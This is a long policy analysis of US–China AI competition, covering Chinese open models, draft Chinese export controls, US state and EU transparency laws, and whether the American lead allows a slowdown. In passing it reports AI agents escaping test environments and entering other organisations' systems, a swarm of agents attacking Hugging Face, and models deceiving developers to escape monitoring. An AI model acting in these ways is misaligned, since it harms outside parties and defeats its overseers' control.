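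The rule on derived models is meant to stop a supplier from renaming Qwen and selling it to the Pentagon, but it could be hard to apply. Cursor built its Composer 2 agent on a version of Kimi, so the agent would presumably count as derived. Thinking Machines used Kimi's outputs only for some early training data for Inkling, and the company's own records may be the only good evidence of how much those outputs affected the model.

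Washington has not banned commercial use of Chinese models. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article relaying Axios, the Commerce Department considered in 2025 putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively have blocked American access to their technology without a license. As of October 2026, it had not listed them over distillation. Supporters of a ban worry about dependence and don't want to reward companies they accuse of copying American models. Opponents point out that American businesses would lose cheap tools. A ban would also do little against hackers, who could download the weights anyway.

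Officials are also considering a milder measure that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim is to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. John Moolenaar welcomed the idea. He and another House committee chairman have already sent letters to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker about their use of Chinese AI. Disclosure would help customers only if companies also had to say where the model runs, because the risks to a customer's data are very different on a Chinese server than on an American one.

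### American open models

Another response is to offer businesses American alternatives, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, Amazon's Ergo and the startup Reflection AI's Beam. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection, according to Zhou. Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models from anyone, because people who run them need chips.

Chan thinks American labs are making a mistake by giving up on open weights, since developers around the world will build on whatever models are easiest to get. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI sells access to closed models, but many people without that financial interest also worry about misuse.

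American open models would reduce dependence on China and give users weights from a developer that American courts can reach. They would not reduce misuse, because a hacker can strip the safeguards from an American model just as easily. They have to be good enough to attract users, and in early December the best of them, Ergo, was still about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Beijing's plans to limit releases

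Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had spent about a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials wanted to protect national security and keep control of advanced technology. Huang and Li reported that officials were also considering a stricter review before release, after which they could make a lab delay publication or exclude foreign users. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the talks had covered foreign downloads of model weights.

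Officials had several reasons. They feared that adversaries could turn Chinese technology against China and knew that Western labs had adopted Chinese methods for saving compute. They had also seen the US government restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos because of its hacking ability. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

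On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a license to export the weights or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that.
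- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did in October, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

The last condition is the broadest, because there are many rankings and the draft doesn't specify which count. A small, cheap model could qualify just by being popular. The draft would also completely ban exports of AI that writes malicious software above certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure or core government systems.

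In practice the license may be a formality for open releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the ministry promises "automatic licensing" for open-source exports. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks officials mainly want to monitor releases, but notes that nobody knows how automatic the licenses will be. Automatic licenses for imported goods usually take ten working days. He also points out that the system would let the ministries delay or block releases in the future.

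Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies, although it is unclear which activities count. Moonshot still published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on November 4. Public comments on the proposed controls closed on November 15, and on December 3 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

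If Beijing started refusing licenses for weights, foreign companies could still use the newest Chinese models through apps and online services, but they would have to send their data to the developers. They could no longer run those models on servers they trust, which is how companies such as Airbnb now keep their data out of China.

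## Transparency laws in the United States and Europe

China's draft export controls would give Chinese officials a say in which models can be exported. Three American states and the European Union have instead passed laws requiring developers to disclose information about their most powerful models. None of these laws exempts foreign companies, but so far most of the burden has fallen on American developers.

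### What the laws require

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws to take effect, in January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has additional obligations.

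All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, listing details such as its languages and intended uses. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

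The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of this, including the thresholds. New York shortens the deadline for reporting incidents and makes large developers register with the state. Illinois does both and also requires a yearly independent audit.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

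| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Training compute | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Revenue for the fullest duties | over $500 million | over $500 million | over $500 million | no threshold |
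| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes | no |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But the states define a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts if this clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. In 2026, American developers disclosed break-ins in which agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Most of these cases would fall outside the definition, and these laws did not force the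 companies to report them.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, under the accord each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that monitoring, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

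On December 3, the companies that signed the accord agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by January 31. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

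### Moonshot and a New York company

The RAISE Act covers models "operating in whole or in part" in New York. If a New York company downloads Kimi K3 and runs it on its own servers, Moonshot's location in Beijing doesn't exempt K3 from the law. Publishing a model's weights also counts as deploying it, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify.

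K3 probably falls outside the law anyway, because its training used too little compute. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot AI says K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese runs used about a fifth of that compute, which would mean roughly 32 trillion tokens for a model like K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro had much more post-training, which the law counts, but to reach the threshold it would have needed about five times the compute of the largest known Chinese runs.

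A future Kimi K4 could cross the threshold, which would make Moonshot a frontier developer with duties that depend on its revenue. NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $300 million in June and more than $1 billion in August. These figures are one month's sales multiplied by twelve, while the law uses actual revenue in a calendar year.

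Moonshot's revenue was running at about $25 million a month in June and $83 million a month in August. If sales held at August's level through December, and no month before June exceeded June, its 2026 revenue would be between $440 million and $650 million. If it reaches its target annual rate of $2 billion by December, it will easily exceed $500 million for the year. Moonshot will therefore probably count as large in 2027, though it would not have in 2026. Alibaba's revenue would count towards the total only if Alibaba controlled Moonshot, and holding shares does not by itself amount to control.

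If Moonshot stayed below $500 million, New York would require it to provide the basic report on K4, notice of critical incidents and honest statements about catastrophic risk. Its usual release page would already contain much of that report. But the main penalties apply only to large developers, so New York could not fine Moonshot for ignoring these duties. Above $500 million, Moonshot would also have to register, publish a risk framework and summarise its tests for catastrophic risks, which no major Chinese developer has done in full for a frontier text model.

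The New York company would have almost no duties under the law, because they fall on whoever trained the model. One badly drafted clause might worry its lawyers, because it allows a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current registration. The law never defines "large frontier model", and only large developers have to register, so a court would probably read the clause as applying only to them.

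Some incidents could go unreported. If K4 did something dangerous on the New York company's servers, Moonshot might never hear of it, and it would have to report the incident only after learning enough to suspect one. The New York company could report it through the state's public channel but wouldn't have to.

New York would also struggle to collect a fine. Moonshot has moved its legal home to mainland China to prepare for a share sale in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026). A Chinese court is unlikely to enforce an American state's penalty. Moonshot's planned deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google would give New York more leverage. Moonshot wants 30% of what these companies earn from hosting Kimi, and New York could try to seize money they owe it. Even if New York collected a first fine, it would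 be at most $1 million, or about 0.1% of Moonshot's annualised revenue.

The answer in California would be similar. SB 53 is not explicitly limited to companies based there, and according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra, the state will probably apply it to anyone selling AI products in California. It would be easier to argue that the law covers Moonshot because of its online subscriptions than because of its free model weights.

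### Alibaba and the European Union

Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million, so the full set of state duties would apply to it as soon as it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which it probably hasn't done yet. States could enforce these duties more easily against Alibaba than against Moonshot, because Alibaba's shares trade in New York and it has a cloud business in the United States. A $3 million fine would hardly matter to Alibaba, but a public dispute with a state government might worry its American customers.

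The EU's lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations probably covers the largest Chinese models. K3 would pass it after about 16 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba reported using 36 trillion for Qwen 3, a much smaller model. The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. Free, open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. K3 might not qualify for this exemption anyway, because its license requires large hosts to negotiate with Moonshot.

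If a Paris company downloaded K3, Moonshot would probably have to notify the European Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, test the model for severe risks and publish a summary of its training data. The Paris company would take on a provider's duties only if it altered the model heavily. Under the Commission's guidelines, that means altering it with more than about a third of the compute used to train the original, which hardly any customer could afford.

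The Commission can demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to withdraw a model. The maximum fine for Moonshot would be about €15 million at its likely 2026 revenue, or around $30 million if its annual revenue reached $1 billion. For Alibaba, whose revenue exceeds $100 billion, it would be more than $3 billion. Alibaba also runs the shopping site AliExpress in Europe, so the Commission could collect a fine from its European business. Moonshot could refuse to cooperate and stop selling in Europe, and Europeans would still have the model weights they had already downloaded.

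The American laws therefore miss Chinese developers mainly because of where legislators set the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment made this point in October 2025, when DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold even though CAISI had found them much easier to hijack than American models. A compute threshold also doesn't account for help from other models. If a developer trains a model on Claude's answers, the computing that went into Claude doesn't count toward the threshold.

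From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would extend the law to the largest Chinese models and to more American ones, although small developers would still have to provide only the basic report and notices.

### Whether disclosure helps competitors

Critics complain that the laws burden Western companies while their Chinese rivals can choose what to publish. This is currently true of the state laws, but there is good evidence that the burden is small. The New York legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. They have an interest in rules that describe what they already do, since such rules burden them less than they burden a competitor that does none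 of it. Still, the two companies would have been unlikely to support the bill if they had expected its audit requirement to make them lose the AI race.

The fines are also small. A $3 million fine equals about 25 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the $65 billion annual rate that NDTV Profit reported for mid-2026. Such small fines weaken the claim that penalties could cripple American companies, but they also mean that the laws work mostly through embarrassment and customers' expectations.

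The complaint that disclosure gives rivals useful information is harder to dismiss. Test results can reveal what a model can do and which approaches are working, and a rival that knows something is possible can stop wasting effort on alternatives. However, the states don't require developers to publish their weights, training methods or data, which would help a competitor most. The laws also let developers redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

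Redactions like these could remove a lot of information. Suppose an American developer lets an independent evaluator study how much its models speed up its own research. The evaluator concludes that the pace of progress has doubled, but the developer redacts most of the evidence because it could help competitors.

The developer's reason would be plausible, since a competitor would like to know which parts of AI research a model can take over and how much time this saves. But the redaction would protect the developer from its American competitors as well as from Moonshot, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the withheld material would help anyone. They would have to rely on the evaluator's conclusion, which would still be much better than relying on the developer's.

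Supporters of disclosure can use the same example. If the pace of development doubled, a six-month lead would be worth more, and officials who saw only released models would learn this late. American disclosure can improve estimates of the lead, but they will remain uncertain while Chinese developers' unreleased models stay hidden.

The public learns less from these laws than their titles suggest. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, California will produce a yearly account of incidents, but it will combine the cases and omit the companies' names.

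### Ways to check without publishing everything

Confidential reports to government avoid most of the leakage. They suit information about unreleased models, which is both the most important to the public and the most commercially sensitive. But California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which plans for disasters such as earthquakes and fires and may not be able to tell a careful risk assessment from a careless one. The state can pass incident reports to the federal government, which has more expertise.

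Secrecy also causes problems when governments apply it to the rules. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In August, the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion about frontier regulation. As Nolan (2026) described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, large developers with regular access to officials can prepare for the tests, but small developers can't because they aren't allowed to read about them.

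Independent audits let outsiders see a company's evidence without the company having to publish it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes them as a shift from self-reporting to verification. Illinois auditors will see unredacted documents, though a developer can require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

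An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has kept to its framework and the law's publication rules, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily while releasing a dangerous model. The state is also entitled only to the redacted report, so if a developer hides something important, the auditor may be the only outsider who knows about it. The law would be stronger if a few cleared officials could read the full report.

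Governments can also test foreign models themselves, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3. This doesn't require the developer to disclose anything, and it places no burden on American companies. It works especially well for open-weight models, because testers can remove the safeguards and run the model for as long as they like. They still can't see the training data or any unreleased model. Of the four remedies, only this one already produces safety information about Chinese models regularly.

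A government could instead make disclosure a condition of access to its market. The EU already does this in principle, and New York will forbid large developers to deploy frontier models without registering. OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes conditions for government purchases, along with severe-risk tests and audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal lists its main requirements without spelling out the earlier steps they depend on. For instance, a buyer can't compare two companies' safety reports until somebody has decided which tests both must run.

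Governments can best influence a company like Moonshot by setting conditions on market access for the companies that host its models. They could bar Microsoft, Amazon and Google from serving a large Chinese model until its developer published tests for hacking and biological risks. Moonshot would then risk losing its share of the hosts' revenue. Such a rule would not stop anyone from downloading the weights. It would also have to apply to American models of similar ability, or Beijing would have good grounds to call it a trade barrier.

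### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration wants one national AI standard instead of state laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Trump argued in the order that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies must be free from cumbersome rules to win. Supporters of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws had made a similar argument earlier that year, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban from a budget bill.

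A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Either federal agencies have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or Congress has to override it. California's law provides that federal law would prevail.

Companies reasonably complain about inconsistency between state laws. Pozza, Scott and White, writing for the law firm Wiley, note that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline differs from California's 15 days and creates another state standard. But a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few qualifiers, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard. Trump's warning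 of "50 discordant" standards poorly describes these three laws, which share most of their text.

California and New York may let developers follow a federal rule on incident reports if it is at least as strict as their own. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its whole law only if they include equivalent audits. The White House accord does not meet these conditions, because it is voluntary and requires no incident reports.

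Competition with China is a better argument for a single federal transparency law than for no law at all. The federal government can blacklist a foreign developer, set conditions for American cloud companies and use classified information to test models, none of which a state attorney general can do. If Congress overrode the state laws without setting its own requirements, American companies would save a modest amount of work and the rules for Moonshot, a Chinese developer, would not change. Officials would lose their only legal right to regular reports on the risks of unreleased American models.

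## Whether the US lead leaves room to slow down

American transparency laws require developers to describe their models' risks but let them build new models as fast as they like. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to go further and prepare to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier models become more capable. The usual objection to pacing is that China would catch up.

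### The lead as a limit on delay

Safety researchers need time to understand one generation of models before labs build the next, and American labs could give them that time by slowing down. But if Chinese labs carried on at full speed, they would close the gap. Once they were ahead, the most dangerous models would come from developers that Washington cannot regulate. On this reasoning, American labs can safely delay by at most the number of months they lead.

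Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

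Amodei wants the US lead over China to be "as large as possible" so that there is room to slow down. He asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors were weaker.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" of safety work before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger. But Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that in November he put the American lead at 6 to 12 months at best. American companies acting alone could therefore gain a year only if the lead is at the top of that range, and they would use up the whole lead. Two years would require a much longer lead or China's cooperation.

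By contrast, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, concluded from a similar lag of six to nine months that every month counts. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he warned that an "FDA for AI", a regulator like the agency that approves American medicines, could make the US lose the race.

A lab can keep building while officials test a finished model, so the agency's testing need not slow development. ChinaTalk considers a case in which American labs hold each model back for an extra six months. Chinese labs learn from those models and would also have to wait six months longer for them, so the balance might hardly change. But the American labs would lose some sales, and Chinese models would look closer to the best ones customers could buy.

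Sacks also applied his rule unevenly. 80,000 Hours points out that as AI czar he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Delivering all the chips that BIS had approved by May would have shortened the US lead by almost a month, which is more time than a company loses by filing an incident report.

### How long a pause could last

If every American lab stopped improving its models today and Chinese labs kept advancing at the Americans' recent pace, an eight-month lag would close in eight months and a three-month lag in three.

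Slowing down spreads the same delay over a longer period. At half speed, American labs would stay ahead for 16 months if they began with an eight-month lead, and for six months if they began with a three-month lead. By then, they would be only eight or three months behind their original schedule.

Anthropic has said it will delay preparing its next model by at least six weeks, although smaller-scale work continues. Profile reports that Amodei also called a "cooling-off period" promising. It would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to develop the next generation. One 90-day wait would use up a three-month lead. An eight-month lead would cover two such waits and leave two months.

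The Chinese labs would take longer to catch up if they could no longer copy American outputs. IFP estimates that distillation is worth about 6.5 months to them. They could also lose the chips they rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at a third of the compute they can use for the most advanced models. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, losing a third of it costs about two months. Adding these to the lag gives the longest pause before China draws level:

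| What Chinese labs lose | Eight-month lag | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 3 months |
| American outputs | about 14.5 months | about 9.5 months |
| American outputs and rented chips | about 16.5 months | about 11.5 months |

The lower rows are optimistic because they assume that the cutoff is complete and has already taken full effect. If blocking distillation removed only half its benefit, the pauses in the middle row would be about 11 and 6 months.

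The top row may be too pessimistic, at least about when China would take the lead. During a pause, American labs would release nothing new to copy. Chinese labs could imitate the existing models until they matched them, but would then have to advance mostly through their own work. The ChinaTalk analysis also adds about two months to the US lead to account for unreleased American models.

The government could limit the computing power that labs use for training instead of imposing a pause. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a chunk of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. In the simple model, halving American training compute shortens the lead by about three months, which would erase a three-month lead but leave about five months of an eight-month one.

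### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, repeatedly heard on a visit to Washington that stricter chip controls would widen the US lead and make the country comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how large the lead needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded in December 2026 that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would let officials put off regulation indefinitely.

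A government could set a minimum measured lead for slowing down by adding a margin for measurement error to the delay it wanted. Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag ranged from about two to eight months, so a cautious official might add five or six months to a 90-day delay and require a lead of eight or nine months. That is only slightly more than most estimates of the lead for mid-2026.

Such a calculation would not satisfy people who think China has hidden strengths. Qian examines several, and her evidence on talent is the most mixed. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. However, all 100 had already left China, so the figure leaves out people who never left, and a growing share of people who study in China now stay there. She also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff and that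 leading Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones. But ByteDance and Alibaba can afford far larger teams than DeepSeek. She argues more convincingly that even a real brain drain would be too slow to matter during a pause.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it lacks the chips and memory to turn more electricity into useful compute. That shortage should still limit China during a pause of several months. Over several years, Chinese factories might make enough chips to use the extra power. Qian also points out that China has less electricity per person than the United States and that industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Neither fact matters much to a data center, because it needs power at one site and Chinese planners can build power stations to supply it.

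The supposed data advantage is the weakest of the three. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so labs in both countries start by training on much the same internet data, most of it Western. Platforms such as WeChat block other companies' crawlers, but Tencent, which owns WeChat, can presumably still use its own data. Qian adds that the first stage of training has fallen from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, though a share of compute is a poor measure of how much data is worth. She also finds that China's industry for specialised post-training data is far less developed than America's, which fits Chinese labs' complaints about local vendors.

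Being ahead may also matter less than both Amodei and Sacks assume. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. If falling a few months behind would not be disastrous, American labs could slow down for longer than their lead.

### Limits on ability

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The leading American companies would reach a limit first, and Chinese labs could keep improving until they reached it too. If the American companies took longer to prove their safeguards than Chinese labs took to catch up, they would lose their lead.

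OpenAI suggests measuring models by perplexity, which is how well they predict text. Anyone with the hardware could calculate it for an open-weight Chinese model without asking the developer, though not for an unreleased one. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. His objection matters for China because Moonshot improved Kimi K3.1 Pro largely through post-training, and a perplexity limit might have missed most of that improvement.

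### What Beijing says about slowing down

Chinese officials call for control of AI but have not embraced a slower pace. At the White House in September, Xi Jinping spoke of ensuring that AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shanghai in July, he warned against "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

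China responded to Amodei's essay with concern that American AI leaders were coordinating to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The suspicion is easy to understand, since Amodei also asked for tighter chip controls in the essay.

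Chinese safety researchers, including those at Fangcun, share some of Amodei's worries about losing control of AI, but they have mostly asked for more testing.

President Trump has also rejected a slowdown. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. But he has said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

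### The official talks

The US and China have made modest agreements about AI. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). During Xi's state visit in September 2026 they established an AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

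Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, which he has worked on with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The word "major" is vague, and the agreement does not commit either country to train models more slowly. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

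Amodei expects agreements to get harder as they cover more. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he lists bans on clearly dangerous uses, joint tests before release, limits on how fast AI may improve itself and, hardest of all, a broad slowdown or temporary halt. He thinks a slowdown or halt is unlikely soon because either side could cheat.

### Checking an agreement through chips and data centers

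The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify a pacing deal, since AI does not give off gases that a satellite can detect. But large data centers use a lot of electricity and need visible buildings and cooling equipment, so inspectors could find them, count their chips and compare the count with manufacturers' sales records. Nvidia did something similar at Megaspeed, where its count was 50,000 chips short.

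The difficulty is that a forbidden training run could use only a small part of a country's chips. An agreement might prohibit runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. A lab could reach that threshold in 90 days with about 32,000 H100s, each working at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly 1% of China's compute by ChinaTalk's April count, and the April and November estimates differ by about 100 times that amount.

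Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, because a cluster can serve customers one week and train a model the next. They might inspect operating records or install monitoring equipment, but a government could fear that they would steal its companies' methods. Limits on automated AI research would be even harder to check, since much of that work is writing code and running smaller experiments. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators to check those limits, and Chinese labs would have to admit them too.

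Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a deadly accident to push Trump into demanding that Xi stop. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confidently verify China's compliance does not exist today. IFP wants the two governments to use their dialogue to prepare verification measures before they need them. Preparing early would help even if they never agreed to slow down, because inspectors cannot improvise a reliable chip count during a crisis.

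### Leverage and distrust

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would increase US leverage in negotiations. China would have more reason to accept mutual limits if it expected to fall further behind without them. It would have less reason to accept them if it expected to catch up soon, because a freeze would lock in its disadvantage.

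Controls can also provoke resistance. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". Beijing also has leverage, because American weapons makers depend on Chinese rare earths and American data centers on Chinese components. After the November chip rule, an economist quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) said Washington needed to address the problems it had created.

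Controls do not prevent every agreement. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI three days after BIS announced the remote access rule. But neither side gave up much to reach it. A slowdown would require a far larger concession from China, because its companies would have to stop short of their American competitors.

Leverage also requires something to trade. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". But unless Washington eases the controls in return, Beijing gains little from accepting verified limits, apart from a safer world in which it remains behind. Easing them too readily would give away the lead that was supposed to make pacing safe. The controls also push China towards domestic chips, which do not appear in Nvidia's sales records and would be harder for foreign inspectors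 to count. The controls are therefore most likely to help if Washington offers to relax some of them in stages, as inspectors confirm that China is complying with the agreement.
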